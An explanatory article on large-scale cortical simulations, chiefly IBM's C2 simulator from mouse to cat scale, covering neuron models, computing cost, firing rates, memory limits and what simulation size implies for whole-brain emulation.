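# Large-scale cortical simulations from IBM's C2 onward, and what their growth says about whole-brain emulation timelines

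## What does the size of a brain simulation measure?

A large-scale cortical simulation is a computer program that calculates, moment by moment, the electrical activity of millions or billions of model neurons in a network like that of a mammal's cortex. The cortex is the outer layer of the brain, which perception, memory, language and thought depend on. Neuroscientists build these programs to study networks too large to record from cell by cell, and computer engineers build them to test machines modelled on the brain. Between 2006 and 2009, a group at IBM enlarged a simulator called C2 from part of a mouse's cortex to a network with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. The group projected that a network on the scale of the human cortex would run at close to real time in 2019.

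Growth like this has encouraged forecasts of whole-brain emulation (WBE), a software model of a particular brain that is faithful enough to behave as that brain would. Simulations have already reached the human brain's neuron count, so extending the trend to that count does not give a date for WBE. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, both common estimates for a whole human brain. Fourteen years earlier, *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reported an IBM simulation of 530 billion neurons, but noted that it was not a biologically realistic model of a human brain.

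Nobody has emulated a human brain, or a mouse's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places emulation of both at the proof-of-concept stage. Scientists in a new Stanford initiative aim to build a digital twin of the human brain, but they still have to collect the data to train it, which they plan to do over five years, according to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026). What these programs compute helps explain how a simulation can have as many neurons as a brain without emulating it.

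### Neurons, spikes and time steps

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons through contacts called synapses, and a neuron in the cortex has thousands of them. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond, along its output fibre to all the neurons it contacts. The average number of spikes a neuron sends per second is its firing rate, in hertz (Hz). If a program updates a neuron a thousand times per simulated second, a neuron firing at 5 Hz sends no spike in about 995 of those updates.

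The largest simulations use point neurons: model neurons with no spatial shape, which a few variables describe completely. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the main variable is the voltage V, which follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

Here I(t) is the current from the synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, and V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to without input. The constant τ sets how quickly the effect of past input fades. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike, resets V and, after a short delay, adds a pulse of current to every neuron that receives the spike. Feng and colleagues built their whole human-scale network from neurons of this kind.

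In a real neuron, an input far out on a branch weakens on its way to the cell body, and neighbouring inputs can strengthen or cancel each other before they get there. A compartment model reproduces some of these effects by dividing the neuron into many connected pieces, each with its own voltage and ion currents, so that current flows between neighbouring pieces whenever their voltages differ. Modellers often describe each piece with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the opening and closing of ion channels in the membrane. These equations generate the spike, so the programmer need not insert it at a threshold. This detail takes computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second, across models ranging from point neurons to neurons of just five compartments.

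Computers cannot follow a voltage continuously, so the program advances in time steps, usually of 0.1 or 1 millisecond. The shorter step times each spike more precisely but requires ten times as many updates. A simulation's slowdown is the number of seconds it takes to compute one second of brain activity, so a slowdown of 1 is real time. IBM's run of 530 billion neurons had a slowdown of 1,542, so one second of activity would have taken almost 26 minutes to simulate. Wong and colleagues simulated half a second in each experiment, using 500 steps of 1 millisecond.

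### Two meanings of "human-scale"

Researchers call a simulation cat-scale or human-scale when it has about as many neurons and synapses as that animal's cortex or brain. Its wiring and behaviour need not match the animal's, and the biological counts used for the comparison are uncertain.

Many of the modern counts come from a method that Herculano-Houzel and Lent first applied to the rat. Researchers dissolve a piece of brain in detergent until only a suspension of cell nuclei remains, stain the nuclei and count those in a few tiny samples under a microscope. An antibody that marks neurons then shows what share of the nuclei belonged to neurons. The cat figures below, from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, are double the counts from one hemisphere of one cat. The human figures come from *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014).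 The mouse figures come from a compilation, wiki.undernet.uy's *Número de neuronas de los animales*, which credits the same group but also lists an estimate of only 4 million neurons for the mouse cortex.

This method cannot count synapses, because they have no nuclei, so the last column of the table is only a rough estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues give figures for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, the largest piece that anyone has densely reconstructed. Software detected 523 million synapses among its roughly 120,000 neurons, or about 4,400 per neuron. The table multiplies the neuron counts of all four species by this ratio, although neurons in larger brains may well have more synapses.

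| Animal | Neurons, cortex | Neurons, whole brain | Synapses, cortex (at 4,400 per neuron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 14 million | 71 million | 60 billion |
| Rat | under about 65 million | 200 million | under about 290 billion |
| Cat | 250 million | 1.2 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Human | 16 billion | 86 billion | 70 trillion |

The figure for the rat's cortex here is only an upper limit, based on Herculano-Houzel and Lent's finding that almost 70% of the rat's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The human cerebellum has an even larger share, with 69 billion neurons compared with 16 billion in the cortex and about 0.7 billion in the rest of the brain. A "human-scale" simulation may therefore have 16 billion neurons or 86 billion, depending on whether its makers meant the cortex or the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues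 reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the brain's neurons, far more than the human cortex contains.

IBM used round figures of 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses for the human cortex. The neuron figure is defensible. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and within each study the highest count was at least double the lowest. The synapse figure amounts to 10,000 per neuron, more than twice the ratio in the mouse sample. Wong and colleagues cite one estimate of 60 trillion synapses for the human brain and another of 240 trillion. IBM's cat figures are further from the biological count. The group assumed that a cat's cortex has about three times as many neurons as the table gives, and its cat-scale network of 2009 had about 1.6 billion, more than six times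 the table's figure. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain, and that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion.

Mistaking the cortex for the whole brain makes progress look several times greater than it is. Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, gave IBM's figure of 20 billion neurons as the total for the brain, so a run of about one billion neurons came to 4.5%. The same run is about 1% of the whole brain's 86 billion neurons.

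### Simulation and emulation

Even a simulation with the right number of neurons for the right part of the brain may reproduce only some of how the brain works. The usual terms for describing how much a program reproduces come from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), published at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The roadmap defines a simulation as reproducing some of a system's properties and an emulation as reproducing all the relevant ones, including the internal causal dynamics, the process by which each state of the system leads to the next.

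Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation more strictly. A system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if the two start from nearly the same state, receive the same inputs and give the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this definition may rule out even simulating a brain. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, and in a chaotic system a tiny error at the start grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains function despite being noisy. If a model's errors stayed below the brain's own noise, it would behave as the original might have, and they think that is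 close enough.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would contain the memory trace if one existed, and could report that there was none if it didn't.

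Cortical simulations compute activity neuron by neuron, but they also fall short of emulation because the network is not a copy of any individual's brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set how many neurons each small region has and how likely two regions are to connect, but assigned the connections between individual neurons at random. They also left out plasticity, the change in synaptic strength with activity that scientists think underlies learning and memory, because they judged the biological evidence too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain.

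The roadmap ranks the detail an emulation might need on a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala proposed at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Levels 1 to 3 describe the brain coarsely, as modules, connected regions or populations of neurons with averaged activity. Level 4 is the spiking neural network, in which individual neurons fire and synapses have changing states. Level 5, electrophysiology, adds ion channels, concentrations and currents, and usually involves compartment models. Levels 6 to 11 are molecular, starting with the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, then adding proteins and gene expression, and eventually single molecules and quantum interactions. The computing power required rises steeply with the level of detail. Feng and colleagues' network belongs at level 4 at best, because its synapses never change.

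An informal poll at the workshop found a rough consensus for levels 4 to 6. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or below was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and chemical signals inside the cell contribute. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least initially. Finding a level below which fine detail stops affecting larger-scale behaviour would settle the matter. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that WBE is infeasible if the brain has no such level. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list as unresolved the question of which biological details are necessary.

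### What it takes to compare two runs

A neuron count measures little beyond the size of a network. To compare two simulations, we also need the number of synapses, the slowdown, the firing rate and the type of neuron model. The number of synapses matters because each spike has to reach all of a neuron's targets, and the number of targets varies widely between simulations. The 530 billion neurons in IBM's 2012 simulation had about 260 synapses each, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands. The firing rate matters because the computer has fewer spikes to deliver when neurons fire less often.

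In a hypothetical example, two groups each simulate one billion point neurons. In run A, every neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires at 10 Hz, and a simulated second takes 10 seconds to compute. In run B, every neuron has 1,000 synapses and fires at 1 Hz, and a simulated second takes 100 seconds to compute. Multiplying total synapses by firing rate and dividing by the slowdown gives 10 trillion spike deliveries per second of computing in run A and 10 billion in run B. The rates differ a thousandfold, yet both groups can truthfully announce a simulation of a billion neurons. If run B had used compartment models, even this comparison would be misleading, because it leaves out the work of updating the neurons.

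Published reports do not always give all five figures for a run. Feng and colleagues state the number of neurons and synapses and the neuron model, and report that the machine sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations per second. Their run has the most synapses per neuron of any of its kind at the full human neuron count, but its speed cannot be compared with that of IBM's runs because they give neither a slowdown nor a mean firing rate.

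## How did IBM's C2 simulate a cortex, and what limited its size and speed?

C2 was clock-driven for neurons and event-driven for synapses, because its networks had thousands of synapses for every neuron. A clock-driven program updates every part of a network at each tick of a clock. An event-driven program jumps from one spike to the next and updates only what that spike affects. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues explain in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* that clock-driven programs are easier to write and work with any neuron model, while event-driven ones can time spikes exactly if the model is simple.

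This mixture saved much computation. *Anatomy of a Cortical Simulator*, a 2007 paper, sets out the team's design, and Modha (2007), one of its two authors, summarised it on a blog in *Archives for 2007*. The largest network in the paper had 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, a size the team called rat-scale. Updating every synapse each millisecond would have taken 442 trillion updates per simulated second. If each neuron fires once a second and the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive, the number falls to less than a trillion.

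### One tick of the clock

At each tick, every processor first updates the neurons in its own memory. C2 used point neurons, but with a wider range of behaviour than the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The model came from Eugene Izhikevich, then at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, and in its usual form it consists of two equations:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts (mV), t is the time in milliseconds, and I is the input from synapses and any outside stimulation. The variable u stands for slower processes that pull the voltage back down after a spike. When v reaches 30 mV, the program records a spike, resets v to a value c and adds a value d to u. The values of a, b, c and d determine whether the neuron fires steadily, in bursts, or more and more slowly under constant input.

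The squared term produces the spike. Suppose b is 0.2, a common choice, and the cell has no input. It rests at −70 mV with u at −14, where both right-hand sides are zero. If a sudden input raises the voltage before u has time to change, the cell spikes only if the voltage passes −55 mV. At −60 mV, the first equation gives dv/dt = −2, so the voltage sinks back. At −50 mV, dv/dt is +4 and grows as v rises, so the voltage climbs to 30 mV without further input.

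The model's two equations take little computation. Izhikevich (2004) compared eleven neuron models and estimated that this one needs 13 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, compared with 5 for the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron and 1,200 for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. These estimates exclude dendrites and synapses. The comparison also credits the model with 21 of the firing features seen in real neurons, against 3 for the simplest model. However, the equations only imitate the shape of the activity. Nothing in them corresponds to a particular ion channel, so a modeller cannot use them to study what happens when a drug blocks one.

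After the update, the processor checked which of its neurons had fired. Each spike had to reach about 8,000 synapses, most of them in other processors' memory, and sending a separate message to each synapse would have overloaded the machine. C2 therefore combined all the spikes going from one processor to another in the same step into a single message.

The networks' wiring made it effective to pack spikes into shared messages. *Scaling, stability and synchronization in mouse-sized (and larger) cortical simulations* (Ananthanarayanan and Modha, 2007) describes a network of 32,768 groups with 500 neurons each. Every group projected to 100 others, chosen at random, and each neuron made 80 synapses in each of those groups, so its 8,000 synapses were in only 100 groups. If each processor holds whole groups, a spike needs at most 100 messages, and the receiving processor can distribute it locally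 to the 80 synapses in each target group. At 5 Hz, two or three of a group's 500 neurons fire in a typical millisecond, and their spikes can travel together because they have the same 100 target groups.

A real spike takes time to travel along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, so C2 delayed its delivery. In the mouse-sized network, spikes from excitatory groups, which make other neurons more likely to fire, had delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds. Spikes from inhibitory groups, which make other neurons less likely to fire, had a fixed delay of 1 millisecond. Brette and colleagues describe the usual way to program such delays, a circular list with one slot for each time step. With 1-millisecond steps, a spike due in 7 milliseconds goes into the slot seven places ahead of the current one. When the clock reaches that slot, the program delivers all the spikes in it and reuses the slot. Delays add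 little computation because the program stores and fetches each event only once.

When a spike arrives, the synapse passes its input to the receiving neuron. The simulator can then ignore that synapse until the next spike, even though the current it causes takes some time to fade. Brette and colleagues explain that this works because, if the currents from many synapses fade at the same rate, their sum fades at that rate too, so one variable per neuron can replace thousands. The shortcut fails for some kinds of synapse, such as those that saturate, where a second spike has less effect than the first.

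C2 also simulated learning through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that strengthens a synapse if its spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens it if the spike arrives shortly afterwards. To compare the two times, C2 had to update a synapse whenever the sending or receiving neuron fired. At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, that makes two updates per synapse per simulated second.

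All the processors had to synchronise before each new time step. The time step and the shortest spike delay were both 1 millisecond, so a spike could affect a neuron on another processor at the next step, and no processor could safely run ahead. The whole simulation therefore ran only as fast as the processor with the most work.

### The cost of one simulated second

Brette and colleagues give a formula for the computing that a clock-driven simulation needs for each second of brain activity, and Sandberg and Bostrom adopt it in their roadmap:

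cost = cU · N/dt + cP · F · N · p

N is the number of neurons, dt the time step in seconds, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The constants cU and cP are the computation needed to update one neuron and to deliver one spike through one synapse (a synaptic event). The first term counts neuron updates, which happen even when no neuron fires, and the second counts synaptic events, which require a spike.

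A network of 900 million neurons with 10,000 synapses each is close to the size that IBM announced in 2009. With a time step of 1 millisecond, simulating one second takes 1,000 updates per neuron, or 9×10^11 in total. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, the neurons produce 900 million spikes in that second, and each spike reaches 10,000 synapses, for a total of 9×10^12 synaptic events. The table gives both counts, in trillions, for a shorter time step and a higher firing rate.

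| Time step | Firing rate | Neuron updates (trillions) | Synaptic events (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1 Hz | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.1 ms | 1 Hz | 9 | 9 |
| 1 ms | 5 Hz | 0.9 | 45 |
| 0.1 ms | 5 Hz | 9 | 45 |

The first row fits the team's 2007 findings. Assuming a time step of 1 millisecond, Modha counted 896 billion synaptic updates against 55 billion neuron updates for the rat-scale network at 1 Hz, and concluded that synapses accounted for most of the memory, computation and communication. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, gives a step of 0.1 milliseconds for the larger runs of 2009, which puts the example in the second row, where the two counts are equal.

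Brette and colleagues expect a neuron update to take more computation than a synaptic event, which is often just an addition. They therefore think that updates would probably take most of the time in a case like the second row, where the counts are equal. C2 may have been an exception. Its neurons needed unusually little computation and its synapses unusually much, since the learning rule required a second visit to each synapse and some arithmetic on both visits. The formula alone is not enough to determine which term was larger.

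Researchers still divide the cost in this way. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) gives the network size at which the two terms are equal, assuming that any two neurons connect with a fixed probability. For a network in which the number of synapses per neuron is fixed instead, the same condition becomes

p = (cU/cP) / (F · dt)

At a firing rate of 1 Hz, if one neuron update takes as much computation as one synaptic event, the total computation for each is equal at 1,000 synapses per neuron with a time step of 1 millisecond, and at 10,000 with a step of 0.1 milliseconds. If a neuron update takes ten times as much computation as a synaptic event, both figures rise tenfold. According to the same work, detailed neuron models need more computation because each step requires more arithmetic and the steps are usually shorter.

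A longer time step is less precise, which matters for a learning rule that depends on the order in which two neurons fire. Sandberg and Bostrom think it prudent to assume that brain emulation needs a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds. C2's original 1-millisecond step falls within that range, and the 0.1-millisecond step is well below it.

### Why a slowdown needs a firing rate

If a machine runs the example network with a 1-millisecond time step and the neurons fire at 1 Hz, assume the slowdown is 100. If neuron updates and synaptic events take equal computing time, raising the firing rate to 5 Hz increases the total from 9.9 to 45.9 trillion operations and the slowdown to about 460. With a 0.1-millisecond step and the same starting slowdown of 100, the same increase in firing rate would raise the slowdown to 300, or to only about 136 if each update also took ten times as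 long as a synaptic event. Correcting a published slowdown for a different firing rate therefore requires knowing the time step and something about the relative computing time of updates and synaptic events.

The team's technical account of the rat-scale run reported that each simulated second took 9 seconds of computing per hertz of firing, so the simulation ran 9 times slower than real time at 1 Hz and 45 times slower at 5 Hz. This calculation treats the time spent updating neurons as negligible, which is a fair approximation for a step of 1 millisecond. Two years later, Modha listed the same run as "10 times slower than real-time" without giving the firing rate, so a reader of that list alone could not tell that a more active network would have run several times slower.

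Synaptic throughput, the number of synaptic events simulated per second of computing, avoids much of this trouble. It equals the number of synapses times the firing rate, divided by the slowdown, and is the figure that distinguished the hypothetical runs A and B.

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a measure of this kind, synaptic updates per second, because synapses (or compartments, in more detailed models) account for most of the computation. Other groups report it directly. Pastorelli (2019), for instance, gives speeds of 2.3 to 4.1 billion synaptic events per second for networks of up to about 70 billion synapses.

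Two of C2's early runs rank differently by slowdown and by throughput. The first, which Modha (2007) announced in February of that year, simulated 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, firing at 1 Hz, and ran 10 times slower than real time. The second simulated a mouse-sized network of about 16 million neurons with 8,000 synapses each, firing at 4.95 Hz, and took 168 seconds to compute 5 seconds of activity, a slowdown of 34. The second run's slowdown was more than three times greater, but it processed about 19 billion synaptic events per second, nearly four times the first run's 5 billion, on twice as many processors. The rat-scale run reached about 49 billion.

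Throughput doesn't count neuron updates, so it can also be misleading when few neurons are firing. It then drops towards zero, even though the processors still perform 10,000 updates per neuron per simulated second with steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

### Memory and the largest possible network

Memory limited the size of the network. A program that has to fetch synapses from disk cannot run anywhere near real time, so C2 kept every synapse in the machine's main memory. Each synapse needs a record of at least its strength, the neurons it connects, and whatever the learning rule has to remember about recent spikes. Modha gives 16 bytes per synapse as the maximum for the rat-scale network. With records that size, its 442 billion synapses take up 7.1 of the supercomputer's 8 terabytes. Even at 100 bytes each, its 55 million neurons would fit in less than a thousandth of the memory.

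C2's networks grew roughly in step with the memory of the machines they ran on. The machine's total memory came to about 20 bytes per synapse for the first run, 18 for the rat-scale run and 17 for the largest run of 2009, which had 8.61 trillion synapses in 144 terabytes. Across these three runs, the number of synapses grew about 170-fold. The mouse-sized run had about 30 bytes per synapse, on a machine with 4 terabytes. Storing each synapse took less than these figures, because the memory also had to hold the neurons, the messages and the program.

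Memory limited the size of the network C2 could simulate. A slower computer with the same memory could have run the same network, but it would have taken longer. Adding processors to IBM's Blue Gene/L increased both computing power and memory, because each processor came with 256 megabytes. At 16 bytes per synapse, that is enough for 16 million synapses, or 2,000 neurons with 8,000 synapses each. The rat-scale network had about 1,700 neurons per processor, which left little room for more.

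Fitting more synapses into the same memory requires tradeoffs. IBM's next simulator, Compass, stored each synapse as a single bit. Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) report in *Compass* that this took 32 times less storage than C2's synapses, but a one-bit synapse cannot strengthen gradually, as C2's could. Other programs don't store connections and instead recompute them from a random seed each time a spike has to be delivered. This takes more computing time and makes it hard to preserve changes to synapses from learning.

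### What held back the speed

Neither shortcut would have made C2's existing networks run in real time, because speed depended on how fast the processors could process updates and exchange spikes. The arithmetic was probably the smaller problem. The rat-scale machine had a peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second. Each simulated second required 55 billion neuron updates of 13 operations each, or about 0.7 trillion operations, which would take less than a hundredth of a second at that speed.

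Modha's budget for a near real-time run allowed 175 operations per synapse per second, or roughly 90 for each of the two updates. The run took 9 seconds per simulated second at 1 Hz, long enough in principle for the machine to do more than 900 operations per synaptic update. A simple learning rule is unlikely to need so many. The processors probably stood idle for much of the time, waiting for the next synapse's record to arrive from memory or for another processor to finish its step.

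Such delays are hard to avoid because the program must fetch thousands of records from many different places for each spike, and it does little with each record before fetching the next. For this reason, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* estimates the bytes a simulation moves as well as the operations it performs. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, the rat-scale network also had to deliver about 440 billion spikes to synapses per simulated second. Modha calculated that the machine's links could keep up with real time only if each delivery took no more than 66 bytes, so packing messages efficiently was very important.

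Adding processors helps with both problems only up to a point. Each processor has fewer neurons to update, but spikes must be sent to more processors, and more processors must finish each step before the next can begin. Sandberg and Bostrom consider communication between processors a major bottleneck for densely connected networks, but they also report that well-written simulators often speed up almost in proportion to the number of processors.

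### Who sets the firing rate?

The simulation's speed depended heavily on the firing rate. In a living cortex, that rate results from the wiring, the cells and what the animal is doing. In 2007, the team found that the rate in its networks depended on two settings, and that choosing them poorly could ruin the simulation.

Excitatory neurons, which made up 80% of the network, tend to spread activity, and inhibitory neurons tend to stop it. Ananthanarayanan and Modha varied the maximum strength a synapse could reach through learning and the probability that a neuron would receive an outside stimulus strong enough to make it fire. They tried networks with 1 to 16,000 synapses per neuron. The large networks, with 8,000 and 16,000, had three modes of behavior. In the damped mode, activity died out. In the avalanche mode, each wave of spikes set off a larger one. In the stable mode, which lay between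 these two, activity continued at a moderate rate.

The team could easily push a network into silence or avalanche, but found it "enormously difficult" to keep it stable. With weak stimulation, the more synapses each neuron had, the harder it was to find a maximum synaptic strength that worked. Below a certain level of stimulation, the stable mode seemed to vanish, and raising the maximum strength took the network straight from silence to avalanche. A network that is stable at one size may therefore not remain stable with more synapses per neuron.

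The published firing rates reflect these settings. In the mouse-sized run, every neuron received a stimulus strong enough to make it fire four times a second on average, and the mean firing rate was 4.95 Hz. If each stimulus produced a spike, the experimenters directly caused about four in every five spikes. In a version with twice as many synapses, they stimulated the neurons at 5 Hz and measured a mean rate of 5 Hz. Both runs tested the machine, which had to deliver every spike, but they are much weaker evidence about the cortex because the network mostly fired at the rate its builders imposed.

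Builders can therefore change the reported speed considerably by choosing the firing rate. Brette and colleagues cite an estimate that the average rate in the cortex may be as low as 1 Hz, so a run at that rate is biologically defensible, and it requires about the least computation of any defensible run. At 9 seconds per hertz, one second of activity in the rat-scale network would take 9 seconds to compute at 1 Hz, 45 seconds at 5 Hz, and 15 minutes in an avalanche with neurons firing at 100 Hz.

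## How did C2 grow from part of a mouse cortex to cat scale in three years?

Before IBM's group first ran C2 in December 2006, Eugene Izhikevich, whose neuron model C2 used, had already simulated a much larger network. His run, finished in October 2005, had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10^15) synapses, more than the usual estimates for a whole human brain. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, a blog post, quotes the statement on his website that one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. The simulation was therefore about 4.3 million times slower than real time, and a minute of activity would have taken more than eight years.

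The cluster could not have stored so many synapses. At the 16 bytes C2 allotted to each synapse, they would have filled 16 petabytes, 2,000 times the memory of the machine that later ran C2's rat-scale network. Izhikevich's program instead generated the connections at random as it needed them, according to a survey of large simulations at the end of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The network also could not learn. *large brain simulations*, a web page on work by Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Gerald Edelman, describes it as a simpler version of an existing model, with the same anatomy but no plasticity.

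In 2006, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues in Stockholm used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to simulate 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. The simulation ran 5,942 times slower than real time, according to Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, so one second of activity took about 99 minutes. The group wanted to know whether the cells and wiring of the cortex's upper layers could work as one theory of memory proposes, with the network settling into one of many stored patterns of activity.

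*Large-scale modeling* (Djurfeldt, Ekeberg and Lansner, 2008) explains why such a question might need millions of neurons. Modellers often simulate only a sample of a region's neurons and make up for the missing ones with denser or stronger connections. A few strong signals then replace many weak ones, and the model neurons may fire in unison when real ones would not. The paper's example is the network that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. The simulation distorted the rhythm when it had one excitatory neuron per half-segment of the spinal cord, but behaved naturally with the full 30. By the same reasoning, a large network needs a realistic number of connections, but the Stockholm model had only 500 synapses per neuron.

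C2's first network had 8 million neurons, fewer than the Stockholm model, but it had more than four times as many synapses and ran almost 600 times faster. Most of the speedup presumably came from using simpler neurons, which spared C2 from calculating ion currents in 132 million compartments. The computers were probably not the main reason, because Sandberg and Bostrom put the Stockholm run's computing requirement at 11.5 trillion operations per second, about the peak speed of the 4,096 processors that C2 first used.

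C2 was new because it combined size with individually stored synapses that could learn and, at first, with a speed that Modha called "almost interactive", which let researchers try many settings and watch the results. Its size alone was not new, since even its largest network had about a sixtieth as many neurons as Izhikevich's.

### The runs from 2006 to 2009

C2 reached cat scale in four steps, each on a different Blue Gene machine. Modha announced the first in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (2007) and the second in *Supercomputing 2007* (2007). Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues presented the last step, which comprised two networks, in *The cat is out of the bag* in November 2009. Sources differ slightly on the counts, and the table follows the team's papers where they give a figure.

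| Run | Blue Gene machine | Processors | Memory | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Firing rate | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | L, Almaden | 4,096 | 1 TB | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 ms | 1 Hz | 10 |
| April 2007 | L, Watson | 32,768 | 8 TB | 55 million | 442 billion | 1 ms | stated per Hz | 9 per Hz |
| March 2009 | P, Shaheen | 32,768 | 32 TB | 200 million | 2 trillion | 0.1 ms | – | 100–1,000 |
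| November 2009, measured wiring | P, Dawn | 147,456 | 144 TB | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 0.1 ms | – | 100–1,000 |
| November 2009, probabilistic wiring | P, Dawn | 147,456 | 144 TB | 0.9 billion | 9 trillion | 1 ms | stated per Hz | 83 per Hz |

The largest disagreement is over the number of synapses in the network of 1.6 billion neurons, which is 8.61 trillion in Modha's summary and 8.87 trillion in the paper. The paper's figure is probably better, because Modha also writes that the models had between 5,485 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, and multiplying the lower ratio by 1.62 billion neurons gives 8.89 trillion.

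Only the first run has a clearly stated firing rate. For the runs with 0.1-millisecond steps, Modha gives a tenfold range of slowdowns but no firing rates, and differences in firing rate could easily produce a range that wide. He also writes that the team's latest model ran at 1/83 of real time, again without a firing rate. In the paper, 83 is the slowdown per hertz of firing, with a 1-millisecond step. At 5 Hz, the same network would have run roughly 400 times slower than real time.

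The 2009 result covered two networks, though its best-known description rounds them into one with a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The first had 1.6 billion neurons and wiring based on measurements of real cortex. The second had about half as many neurons, connected by simple probabilities, and a time step ten times longer. The slowdown of 83 applies only to the second. Neither had quite 10 trillion synapses. Vu (2009), in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, an announcement from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, called the result "near real-time", although one second of activity took well over a minute to compute even at 1 Hz.

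Both networks ran on the same machine, filled the same memory and had almost the same number of synapses. One had 80% more neurons because it had about 5,500 synapses per neuron instead of 10,000. A group that wanted a larger headline number could have reduced the synapses per neuron further and simulated more neurons on the same computer.

The round figures may have suited the project's sponsor, the US defence research agency DARPA. By 2009, DARPA was funding the team under a programme called SyNAPSE, which aimed to build electronic hardware that adapts as brains do. Modha described the simulation as equivalent to 1,000 chips with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses each, and said that it compared very favourably with DARPA's published targets. C2 could also test designs for such chips before anyone built them, so the team had reasons to enlarge it that did not depend on copying an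 animal's brain.

### Larger machines supplied most of the growth

From the first run to the last, the number of synapses rose about 177-fold, the machine's memory 144-fold and its number of processors 36-fold. The connection between the size of the simulation and the size of the machine is clearer in the three increases between runs than in these totals.

| Period | Processors | Memory | Synapses |
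|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 to April 2007 | ×8 | ×8 | ×8.8 |
| April 2007 to March 2009 | ×1 | ×4 | ×4.5 |
| March to November 2009 | ×4.5 | ×4.5 | ×4.5 |
| Whole period | ×36 | ×144 | ×177 |

The middle row is close to a controlled comparison. The Shaheen machine had the same number of processors as the one at Watson but four times the memory, and its network had 4.5 times as many synapses. Over the whole period, the 177-fold growth in synapses is the product of 36 times as many processors, four times as much memory per processor, and about 1.2 times as many synapses per byte. Only the last factor reflects denser use of memory, and it accounts for about 4% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

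For the first increase, the team moved C2 from a small Blue Gene/L at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California to a much larger machine of the same generation at the company's Watson research centre, where the Stockholm group's simulation had also run. The move took four months and produced an almost ninefold increase, the largest of the three. The team then had to wait nearly two years for the next machine.

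The team got access to Dawn partly through good timing, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was installing the machine in the spring of 2009. Vu calls this early access essential to the project's success. Michel McCoy, who directed the laboratory's computing programme, said that runs using every node and all the memory also helped to find faults in the new hardware and software. Ordinary users of a busy supercomputer seldom get the whole machine, so a group with equally good software but no similar arrangement might have published a much smaller network.

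The software mattered too, because a program that leaves its processors waiting most of the time gains little from having 36 times as many. The model was also more detailed by 2009. The first network had used what Modha called a "synthetic pattern" of connections, whereas much of the 2009 model's wiring followed statistics from the most detailed study then available of the circuits in a cat's cortex. The newer model also included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. The simulated synapses reproduced how four major types of channel respond over time and to voltage.

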